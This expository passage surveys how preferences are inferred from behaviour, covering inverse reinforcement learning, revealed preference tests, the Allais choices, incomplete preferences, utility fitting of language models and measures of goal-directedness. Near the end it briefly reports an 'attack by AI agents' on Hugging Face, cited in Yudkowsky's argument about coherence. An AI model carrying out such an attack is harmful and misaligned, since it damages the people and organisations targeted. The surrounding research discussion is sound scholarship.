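In some environments, even rewards that depend only on the state remain ambiguous. Suppose an agent has to alternate between a hall and one of two side rooms. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward for the hall and subtracting 10 from the reward for each room doesn't affect the agent's choices, because every visit to the hall leads to a room, where the discounted loss of 9 cancels the gain. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows exactly when this ambiguity is absent. State rewards are determined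 up to a constant if and only if, for every non-constant function Φ of the state, there is some state where the agent's action affects the average of Φ at the next state. If rewards may depend on actions, no amount of data from the same environment is enough to determine them up to a constant.

### Changing the environment

A change in the environment can separate immediate from future rewards. Cao and colleagues consider two agents assumed to have the same rewards but different discount factors or transition probabilities. If the difference is large enough in a sense they define, either no reward function fits both policies, or the rewards are determined up to a constant. The first case refutes the assumption that the agents share a reward function. In the second, the scale of the rewards is also fixed, unlike in Amin and Singh's results, because the amount of noise provides a unit.

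*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes all the rewards that produce a given noisy policy. The policy depends only on differences in value between actions in the same state, so raising the value of all those actions by the same amount does not change it. Researchers can impose a further condition to select one reward from the set, but the behaviour does not determine that choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous states and actions and adds that rewards can also vary freely where the agent never goes.

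Even perfect information about one environment may therefore be a poor guide to another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same reward features but different layouts. Rewards learned in the first also work in the second, but rewards learned in the second don't work in the first, because the second layout gives the agent fewer informative choices. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) finds a similar limit for controllers with quadratic costs. If a controller multiplies n measurements by fixed coefficients to set m controls, its policy has only mn coefficients, so observing it for any length of time can determine at most mn unknown parameters.

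Predicting behaviour requires a milder condition than identifying the rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which observing several agents with the same rewards makes it possible to predict optimal behaviour in an unfamiliar environment, even if those rewards remain partly unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such condition, that the transition tables of the observed environments are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

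The 2022 paper also proves that rewards can't be fully identified when part of the environment changes independently of the agent. An agent might value sunny days more than rainy ones, but if it can't affect the weather, it may behave exactly as if it didn't care.

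## Many choices by the same agent

Observers rarely know an agent's whole policy. Economists who study shoppers and savers, for example, usually have a list of choices that one person made from different menus. Such a list can contain contradictions that a single run can't. When outcomes are certain, each menu in a single run is a subset of the previous one, but a shopper who returns next week faces new prices and can afford some things she couldn't before.

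### From purchases to a utility function

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists base the theory of demand on observed purchases instead of unobservable utility. If a buyer takes bundle x when y costs no more, the purchase reveals a preference for x, so the buyer shouldn't take y on another day when x costs no more. This rule compares only two bundles at a time, so a buyer can obey it and still take x over y, y over z and z over x.

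In 1967, Sydney Afriat found a complete test for any finite list of purchases. If xᵢ is the bundle the person bought on occasion i, then xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ when xⱼ would have cost no more than xᵢ at the prices on occasion i, and strictly so when xⱼ would have cost less. In 1982, Hal Varian restated Afriat's condition as the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Under GARP, if a chain of direct preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, then xⱼ must not be strictly and directly revealed preferred to xᵢ. Varian also showed how a computer can check this by recording every direct preference in a table, adding the ones that follow through chains, and looking for a conflict.

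By Afriat's theorem, a list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some non-satiated utility function fits it. "Non-satiated" means that, whatever the buyer has, some slightly different bundle would be better. If any such function fits, so does one for which more of every good is better, so economists can make that stronger assumption without ruling out any more lists of purchases.

They do have to assume one or the other, because a constant utility function fits every possible list. Afriat's proof shows where the assumption comes in. It looks for a utility Uᵢ for each bundle and a positive number λᵢ for each purchase such that, for every pair,

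Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ).

Here λᵢ is how much the buyer values one more unit of money. If it could be zero, we could give every bundle the same utility and satisfy all the inequalities, whatever the buyer bought.

Non-satiation requires a strict preference near every bundle, so the buyer always has something to gain or lose by choosing differently. This assumption is much stronger than Savage's fifth axiom, and the VNM axioms don't include it.

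### One purchase and two purchases

A single purchase can never fail the test, because to fail, the bundle would have to cost less than itself. Suppose a buyer faces prices of 1 and 2 for two goods and buys one unit of the first and two of the second, spending 1 + 4 = 5. This choice fits a utility function equal to each bundle's cost at these prices. Every bundle the buyer could have bought for 5 has utility at most 5, the chosen bundle has utility exactly 5, and more of either good always increases utility.

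In a single trip, the traveller who paid $150 to end up back in San Francisco violated the assumption that more money is better, because the traveller could have kept the money. Afriat's test can't detect waste because it treats whatever the buyer spent as the whole budget.

Now suppose the prices change to (2, 1) and the buyer takes (2, 1), which again costs 5. On the first day, (2, 1) would have cost only 4, so the buyer could have spent the remaining 1 on another unit of the first good to get (3, 1). Since (1, 2) must be at least as good as (3, 1), and (3, 1) is better than (2, 1), the first purchase reveals a strict preference for (1, 2) over (2, 1). On the second day, (1, 2) would have cost 4, so by the same reasoning the second purchase reveals the opposite strict preference.

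Afriat's inequalities give the same answer. The first purchase requires U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁ and the second requires U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible if both λs are positive. So two purchases can rule out every non-satiated utility function, if the buyer had the same one on both days.

Some pairs of purchases are uninformative. If the buyer had taken (2, 1) on the first day and (1, 2) on the second, each purchase would have cost 4 and the alternative 5. The buyer could not have afforded the alternative on either day, so the two choices could not have conflicted. A useful experiment therefore needs many budgets that overlap.

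### A large budget experiment

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave such an experiment to 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions online. In each decision, they divided points between two accounts, within a budget that the computer drew at random. If the budget allowed 100 points in the first account or 50 in the second, for example, they could also choose 40 and 30. The computer then chose one account, with equal chances, and counted only its points. At the end, each person received €0.25 a point for one decision.

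Few people pass an exact test on every decision, so the experimenters measured how badly each person failed. Their score, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index, is the largest fraction to which all the budgets can be shrunk with no violation of GARP remaining. The two purchases above score 0.8, because shrinking the budget of 5 to 80% makes it 4, and the rejected bundle, which costs 4, is then no longer strictly cheaper than the budget. A score of 1 means the original choices don't violate GARP.

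The Dutch subjects averaged 0.881, so their budgets had to shrink by about 12%. In an earlier laboratory version at Berkeley, with 93 students and staff making 50 decisions each, the average was 0.954. Within the Dutch sample, older people's budgets had to shrink by 5.1 percentage points more than younger people's, and low-income people's by 3.3 points more than high-income people's. Household wealth was also 15–19% higher for each standard-deviation increase in the score of the member who managed the finances, after the researchers allowed for income and education.

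A low score doesn't prove that someone has no utility function. Choi and colleagues point out that subjects may miscalculate or click in the wrong place. Their utility may also depend on something besides the two accounts, such as a reference point that shifts between decisions. Each choice can then be optimal even though no single function of the two accounts fits all the choices.

A high score doesn't show that the choices are sensible either. A subject who puts every point in the first account, whatever the prices, scores a perfect 1, because a utility function that counts only that account fits these choices. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so this subject often buys the more expensive points for no benefit. Of the 1,182 subjects, 29 did almost exactly this.

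To catch such cases, the researchers added a mirror image of each decision, with the accounts and their prices swapped. The average score then fell to 0.733. This lower score depends on the extra assumption that the subject doesn't care which account the points are in.

GARP also does not test independence, the VNM axiom that makes a lottery's utility the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The subjects chose between gambles, but a perfect score would show only that some utility function over pairs of accounts fits their choices, not that they maximised expected utility. Testing that requires a stronger condition.

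### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test of independence in 1953. In a common version, a person chooses between lotteries A and B, then between C and D, where drawing one of 100 numbered tickets decides a lottery's outcome.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
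| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A and D. They take the certain million in the first choice, but in the second they accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a much larger prize.

Within each choice, tickets 1–89 pay the same whichever lottery the person picks. The other eleven tickets pay differently, and the difference is the same in both choices. Under independence, the common part shouldn't matter, so a person who strictly prefers A to B must strictly prefer C to D. In terms of expected utility, both comparisons depend on whether 0.11u($1 million) is larger or smaller than 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u(nothing), so no utility function can make a person strictly prefer both A to B and D to C.

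Either answer alone is consistent with maximizing expected utility. With utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.05 for $5 million, A has an expected utility of 1 and B has 0.995. With utilities of 0, 1 and 5 for the same prizes, D has an expected utility of 0.5 and C has only 0.11. A single choice between two different lotteries also cannot rule out a strict ranking of the prizes, because neither lottery is an average of the others on the menu.

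Even together, the two answers don't refute expected utility if the person might be indifferent. An agent with a constant utility function could give any answers. An agent that prefers more money could also give any answers to Allais's two choices if its utilities for the prizes are 0, 1 and 1.1. A and B are then worth 1 each, and C and D are worth 0.11 each, so the agent is indifferent in both choices.

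The observer can exclude these explanations by improving a rejected lottery. Suppose the observer adds a dollar to every prize in B, including the "nothing", and the person still takes A. If the person always prefers more money, they must strictly prefer A to the original B. Taking D over C then contradicts the axioms.

The refutation also requires both choices to offer the same prizes. If the second choice offered $1,000,001 and $5,000,001, a utility function could satisfy the axioms while giving those amounts values unrelated to those of $1,000,000 and $5,000,000. To complete the refutation, we would have to assume that an extra dollar makes little difference to a millionaire. Winning nothing may also be a worse outcome after turning down a certain million than after a gamble that was unlikely to succeed, so we again have to decide how finely to distinguish outcomes.

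### Indifference or no preference

Improving one option slightly can also reveal whether an agent that seems undecided is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. An agent has a gap between X and Y if it neither likes X at least as much as Y nor likes Y at least as much as X. Unlike indifference, a gap violates the completeness axiom.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates the difference with money and keepsakes. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will strictly prefer either one if somebody adds a dollar to it. But an agent that can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may remain undecided even when somebody adds a dollar to the egg.

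X⁺ and Y⁺ are slightly improved versions of X and Y. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it must choose X⁺ over Y and Y⁺ over X. But it might instead choose Y over X⁺ on one occasion and X over Y⁺ on another. If its preferences were complete and transitive, the first choice would show that it strictly prefers Y to X, and the second that it strictly prefers X to Y. No utility function that ranks X⁺ above X and Y⁺ above Y fits both choices.

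The two purchases have the same structure. The buyer took (1, 2) when (3, 1), an improved version of (2, 1), was available, and then took (2, 1) when an improved version of (1, 2) was available. A GARP violation may therefore come from a gap in preferences rather than a cycle of strict preferences.

The test works better in one direction than the other. If the agent takes X⁺, the improvement may have been large enough to outweigh a preference for the other option, so taking X⁺ is good evidence of indifference only if the improvement is very small. If the agent turns X⁺ down, it may not care about the extra dollar, so the observer has to know that the improvement matters to the agent, as with non-satiation.

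This distinction is central to Thornley's criticism of coherence arguments. He argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy. Dominated strategies don't appear in the VNM theorem, which assumes completeness. An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always chooses something, because a choice made without a strict preference can reflect a gap rather than indifference. The improvement test can distinguish the two because they lead to different choices.

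Others have tried to defend completeness with a money pump. Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to A⁻, a slightly worse version, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A⁻, ending up with a worse version of what it started with. Thornley replies that the agent need not make both swaps. It can follow a policy of never taking an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, so after giving up A, it refuses A⁻. This policy protects the agent without ever requiring it to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance which swaps are coming and can plan for them.

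That policy would also make the gap harder to observe. Suppose the agent takes Y over X⁺, and the observer then offers X or Y⁺. The policy forbids X, because the agent likes it less than the X⁺ it turned down, so the agent takes Y⁺. Its choices now match those of an agent that prefers Y to X. To find the gap, the observer would have to offer the choices to separate copies of the agent, or on occasions that the agent treats as unrelated.

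### Utilities fitted to language models

Copies are easy to get when the agent is a language model, because each new conversation starts with no record of the others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this in *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities to the choices of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to answer with one letter. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias towards one letter.

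The answers varied, so the researchers used a model of choice that allows for chance. Each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the language model picks whichever outcome happens to come out higher. The probability that it picks x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If two means are equal, each outcome wins half the time. Every answer has some chance of occurring under any choice of means and variances, so this method measures how well utilities fit and can't strictly refute them.

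The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, whereas choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles in 25% of them. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

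Some models kept choosing the same letter when the options changed places. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as indifference and tested their interpretation by varying the amount of money. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money when the offer rose to $10,000 and the car when the offer fell to $1,000. The answers therefore depend on the amounts, but this doesn't distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences, because an extra $7,000 could close quite a large gap. Adding only a few dollars would have been a stricter test.

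A lack of cycles doesn't rule out indifference either. An indifferent agent that always picked the alphabetically first option would never produce a cycle, and a non-constant utility function would fit its choices perfectly.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made a related criticism of the study's most widely noticed claim, that GPT-4o values the lives of people from some countries above others. They suspected that the forced choice had produced the inequality, so they asked GPT-4o about every pair among 11 of the same countries on both a four-point scale that required it to lean one way and a five-point scale with a neutral middle. GPT-4o favoured some countries on the four-point scale but chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

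The comparison isn't exact, since Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, while the original study estimated how many lives in one country the model would trade for a life in another. Mazeika and colleagues had also warned that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. But if the model says it is indifferent when given that option, its forced answers may show only how it breaks ties.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied a version of the improvement test. They rewrote 100 of the original outcomes in seven versions each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model has a consistent ranking, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the seven-version sequences had no such drop, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. But when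 the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

This measure is strict, because one small dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure, and the choices did mostly follow the intended order. The random-utility formula also allows some dips. Suppose the original outcome's mean utility is 1 above its rival's and their combined variance is 1, so that it is chosen 84% of the time. If an improved version has a mean 1.2 above the rival's but the combined variance is 4, it is chosen only 73% of the time. The drops are therefore evidence against a stable ranking with little noise, but they don't refute the kind of utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

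A utility function that fits a model's forced choices well may also predict little of what the model does elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the texts written for a highly ranked outcome over those written for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Direct encouragement to work hard raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so the models could write better. The fitted utilities could still be correct if the models didn't believe the promise or didn't expect extra effort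 to improve their chances of winning.

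## Assumptions about noise, simplicity and origin

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities with a model that gives every answer some probability, so no answer could refute the fitted utilities. But an answer is still evidence for one utility function over another if it is more likely under the first. An observer can treat a single trajectory the same way, given two assumptions that the VNM theorem doesn't provide: how often an agent with a given utility function makes mistakes, and how plausible each function was before the agent acted.

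### Ten moves to A

A common model of noisy choice makes better actions exponentially more likely. If Q(a) is the value of action a, including what the agent can expect afterwards, the agent chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)),

where the sum is over all the available actions a′. The number β is the agent's sensitivity to value. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always taking the best action.

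Suppose the agent in the two-state environment starts in A and stays there for ten moves. Let r(A) = 1, r(B) = 0 and β = 3. The agent has the same options after every move, so only the next reward matters, and each move goes to A with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.953. Ten such moves in a row have a probability of about 0.62. Under the zero utility function, each move goes to A with probability ½, so ten in a row have a probability of 1/1,024.

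The run is therefore about 630 times as likely under this preference for A as under the zero function. An observer who thought the two explanations equally plausible beforehand should now favour the preference for A by about 630 to 1. If five of the ten moves had gone to B, the run would have been about 5,200 times as likely under the zero function as under the preference for A, but neither run refutes either explanation.

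The zero function loses here only because the model makes an indifferent agent choose at random, which the VNM axioms don't require.

Doubling every utility leaves VNM preferences unchanged, but in this model it makes the agent's choices more consistent unless we also halve β. An agent with r(A) = 3 and β = 1 behaves exactly like the one above, so the observer can learn only the product of r(A) and β.

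A more serious problem is that real mistakes often aren't random. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out that people deviate from rationality systematically, and that repeated mistakes mislead an observer who assumes noise. Suppose the agent prefers B as strongly as the other agent preferred A, but wrongly believes that the switch is broken, so it stays in A ten times. Under the noise model, the probability that an agent that prefers B would do this is about 6 in 100 trillion. The observer therefore almost rules out that the agent prefers B, and becomes more confident in this wrong conclusion after watching for longer.

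### The cost of stating a utility function

Suppose instead that the agent's moves follow no pattern and take it to B, B, A, B, A, A, A, B, A and B. One utility function assigns 1 to exactly this sequence and 0 to every other. If the agent is sensitive enough to differences in utility, it will almost certainly follow this sequence, so the function makes the run nearly 1,024 times as likely as it would be by chance. Each doubling of probability counts as one bit, so the gain is almost ten bits, slightly more than the gain from assuming a preference for A when all ten moves were to A.

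But there are 1,024 functions of this kind, one for each sequence, so it takes ten bits to state which one we mean. In terms of probability, an observer who spread some belief evenly over all of them beforehand gave each only 1/1,024 of that belief, which cancels the gain. One reader of Shah's essay called this kind of function a "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

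"Prefers A" takes far fewer bits to specify. It needs one bit to choose between A and B, and perhaps a few more to set the sensitivity. With the same description, it gains 9.3 bits from ten moves to A and 93 bits from a hundred. A function that picks out an arbitrary sequence of a hundred moves takes a hundred bits to specify and gains at most a hundred.

However, simplicity doesn't always favour rewards for states over utilities for whole sequences. "A at every step" is a short description, so a function that gives 1 to that exact sequence is also short to describe. So is a function that gives one point for each switch between states, and it explains an agent that always switches, which no pair of unequal state rewards can do.

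The VNM theorem by itself allows a simpler description of an agent's preferences, as Shah pointed out in a comment. Ten moves from A allow 1,024 state sequences, which form 523,776 pairs and infinitely many lotteries. A utility function describes the agent's choices among all of these with 1,024 numbers, but the theorem lets each number take any value, independently of the rest. If we also assume fixed state rewards, two numbers are enough, and that further reduction comes from the added assumption.

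### Goals as compression

Ronny Fernandez used this idea to answer Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019). Fernandez accepted that some utility function fits Shah's twitching robot, but compared two programs that could predict the robot's behaviour. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible movement and picks the best. The second program would be longer and no more accurate. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected utility maximiser.

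By this standard, ten moves to A are poor evidence of a goal. "Prefers A" explains them far better than chance does, but the rule "always go to A" explains them equally well and requires no calculation of consequences.

A goal is a shorter description than a list of actions when it accounts for many different actions. In a maze of 100 squares, an arbitrary rule that assigns one of four directions to each square takes two bits per square, or 200 bits in all. Specifying a target square takes fewer than seven bits. A program that uses the goal also needs a method for finding the shortest path, but the same method works in a maze of any size, so in a large enough maze the goal gives the shorter description. The goal can also be used to predict the agent's moves after someone rearranges the walls. For a single run along one corridor, the goal would have little advantage in length, because a list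 of the moves would also be short.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the difference is at most a constant, which hardly matters for a long record of behaviour but could easily exceed the ten bits in dispute for a record of ten moves.

Fernandez also considered a version based on effort. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it's quicker to ask what you would do if you were trying to win. Shah replied that this version is too broad, because many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another reader answered that mice also have goals without being dangerous, and that the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes. Someone else doubted that the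 definition would help in practice, because we have to work out a machine's behaviour to find out whether a utility function predicts it, and we could then check directly whether the machine deceives people.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, suggested two restrictions. The first allows only rewards that depend on the state of the environment, and the second requires short descriptions of both the utility function and the agent's prior beliefs. Requiring a short description of the prior weakens Richard Ngo's objection that some pathological prior will justify any behaviour, because a prior invented to justify one run takes many bits to describe.

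There may also be a physical reason to expect short descriptions. A commenter under Shah's essay argued that a policy with no pattern would need a look-up table larger than the universe. In the two-state environment, the table has 1,023 entries for ten moves, but for 300 moves it has more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Shah answered that a robot could still twitch at random, though he agreed with the broader point. Any machine people can build must have a manageable description, but that description needn't include a goal.

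*Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, turns the idea into a calculation. As *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the method computes the probability that an observed system is a goal-directed agent and not "just a device", starting from a prior that favours utility functions with short programs. It assumes that an agent acts at random a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the best action. If ε is 0.1, an agent that prefers A moves there 95% of the time, and ten such moves in a row have a probability of about 0.60, close to the figure from the exponential model.

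### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues developed a different measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares how well a utility function predicts an agent's actions with how well pure chance predicts them. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible about the agent. In environments like the ones here, these policies follow the exponential model, with a different β for each level. The score is

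max over β of E[Σ (log P_β(a) − log(1/k))],

where k is the number of available actions, the sum is over the agent's decisions and E is the average over its actual behaviour.

The paper's example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. With the best choice of β, the model also predicts 80%, which gives an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for chance. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two actions, which is one bit in the units used above.

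Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the formula uses the best β for each utility function. If β stayed at 1, doubling the utilities would make the mouse that always gets the cheese appear more goal-directed, raising the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018.

The zero utility function is consistent with anything the agent does, but this measure always gives it a score of 0, because the model predicts random choice for every value of β when all outcomes have the same utility.

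If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the measure takes the highest score across a chosen class of functions, so the result depends heavily on that class. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility can depend on the agent's actions, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing variables that exclude the actions, and they mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative. But excluding actions isn't enough if utility can depend on the whole state sequence. In the two-state environment, every run of ten moves would score the full ten bits, because some utility function is maximized only by that run.

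With fixed state rewards, an agent can score low even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable. The agent that always stays where it is scores 0 if it starts in A half the time and in B half the time. State rewards make a move to A equally likely from either state, so they predict its behaviour no better than chance. If it always starts in A, it gets the full ten bits. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if they lead to different parts of the environment.

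They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent had to get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff between them, while a wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. It gained 10 points for reaching the goal square, lost 10 for landing on a cliff square and lost 1 for any other square. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score on the measure fell towards 0, both for the true rewards and for the best state utility function that a small neural network could find.

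Another test used goals of one to four squares and agents that behaved optimally. The score for the true rewards fell as the goal grew, because an easier task gives less evidence that success was deliberate. But the score for the best-fitting function stayed high, because the agents headed for the nearest goal squares and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour well. The measure can therefore favour a narrower goal than the one the agent was pursuing. The experiments were small, and the neural network's scores are only lower bounds because it may miss the best function.

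The measure also can't always separate a goal from a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a later result only through some intermediate state of the world, the agent scores at least as high for that state as for the result. An agent working towards something next week will therefore also appear to have goals for tomorrow. This makes goal-directedness easier to detect, but the observer can't tell from the scores alone which goal is final.

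### An agent that gets everything wrong

In the measure just described, β can be negative, which makes worse actions more likely. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for a utility function that values the cheese, the same as a mouse that always gets the cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this ambiguity affects any attempt to infer what an agent wants, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove it.

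One way to explain an agent's behaviour is to divide the explanation into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's rationality and biases. An explanation is compatible with a policy if applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy. The policy of going to A from every state has at least three compatible explanations.

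| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the state with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the state with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Goes to A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

With an unrestricted choice of planner, any reward function is compatible with any policy, since a planner can ignore the rewards. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because an agent that minimizes −R behaves in every environment exactly like one that maximizes R. Amin and Singh could resolve ambiguity by changing the environment because they assumed that the agent acted optimally.

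Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying a compatible explanation's planner to its rewards produces the policy, so the explanation can't be much simpler than the policy. But a program that produces the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce a planner that always follows it and a reward of zero, so this explanation is about as simple as any compatible one can be. Reversing both the planner and the rewards also takes only a few instructions, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

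They argue, less formally, that a reasonable account of a human being is more complex than these alternatives, because it has to separate mistakes from preferences. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify how much of each price was due to bias. Neither the person's behaviour nor other people's opinions can settle this. When psychologists asked people about the Allais choices in 1974, the subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

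These results assume a reasonable programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, because a language could be designed to express the correct explanation in a single character. Compression is still useful, though. "Take the shortest path to x, whatever the rewards are" is a short description only because it contains a target and a method for reaching it. If that is the shortest way to predict an agent, the agent is goal-directed by Fernandez's definition. Simplicity can therefore support the claim that x helps to predict the agent, but it can't show whether the agent wants to reach x or is failing to avoid it.

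An observer who asks only whether a utility function fits doesn't face this problem, because the definition of fit already assumes that the agent does what is best by its own utility function. Requiring β to be positive in the exponential model is a weaker assumption of the same kind. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and say that observation alone can't justify them. People often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so they must share some of these assumptions. The paper mentions research that starts from the noisy model and then adjusts the planner to fit a person's systematic mistakes, and it doesn't conclude that inference is hopeless.

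### How the agent came about

Knowing an agent's origin can change how plausible each explanation is before the agent acts. Suppose an observer initially thinks indifference is 100 times as plausible as a preference for A. After ten moves to A, the factor of 630 makes the preference about 6 times as plausible as indifference. If the observer instead starts from even odds, having learned that the agent's designers wanted something that would stay in A, the same ten moves make the preference 630 times as plausible as indifference.

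Grace used probabilities in this way to answer Shah, who had shown that expected utility theory is consistent with any behaviour. Grace argued that this means only that the theory never reduces the probability of a behaviour to zero, and that it can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely.

Her argument depends on what happens inside the agent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a better one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings, so the user now pays $6 for a membership without the mornings. Some utility function fits these purchases, perhaps one that values agreeing to things. But suppose the program really has preferences for the user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs them inconsistently from one purchase to the next. By its own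 standards it is wasting money, so it has a reason to change and may behave differently later.

Grace also expects such changes to be modest. A creature that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls, or a ride on a dolphin. So she thinks becoming more coherent will rarely produce preferences over arbitrary histories, even though such preferences are consistent. She calls these hypotheses and says she doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years in which to become coherent.

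Richard Ngo objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have such preferences internally. Grace had suggested in a footnote that a preference might be whatever tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others. Ngo thought this again defined preferences by behaviour, and so brought back Shah's problem. He compared utility to the "health points" that computer game characters lose when hurt. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem about health points would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximising health points.

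In his reply, Shah thought the argument worked if we assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple. He objected to inferring from intelligence alone that an agent cares about anything. Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly and having them strongly, and said that her argument concerned the step from weak to strong. Shah accepted that step, though he didn't know how large the effect was. The summary that AI Impacts published soon afterwards makes the pressure conditional on "some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

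### Whether training removes preferences over histories

In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing had popularised coherence arguments, replied in the comments on *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that Shah's objection missed the point. One can always say that an agent caught in a money pump has a very strong preference for a history with circular trades. But developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good grade. If the grade depends on later outcomes, agents that trade in circles will do badly, and Yudkowsky expected training to "crush out" such preferences. He thought that natural selection had the same effect on animals. He also argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry out that summer's attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face.

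In the two-state environment, the strength of this argument depends on what training rewards. Suppose training rewards an agent for ending in A after ten moves. Half of the 1,024 state sequences end in A, so an agent can switch between states and still get the full reward. If each switch costs a penny, only an agent that stays in A throughout gets the highest reward. An agent with an arbitrary favourite sequence then has only one chance in 1,024 of favouring the right one, and it would need similar luck in every other environment it trained in. An agent with a simple preference for A would do well in all of them.

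However, training affects preferences only through the behaviour it grades. An agent that wants exactly the history in which it stays in A ten times gets the same grade as an agent that prefers A. Training can therefore make arbitrary preferences over histories very unlikely without removing those that lead to the same behaviour. A developer could also grade how an agent does a task as well as the result, which might encourage preferences over histories.

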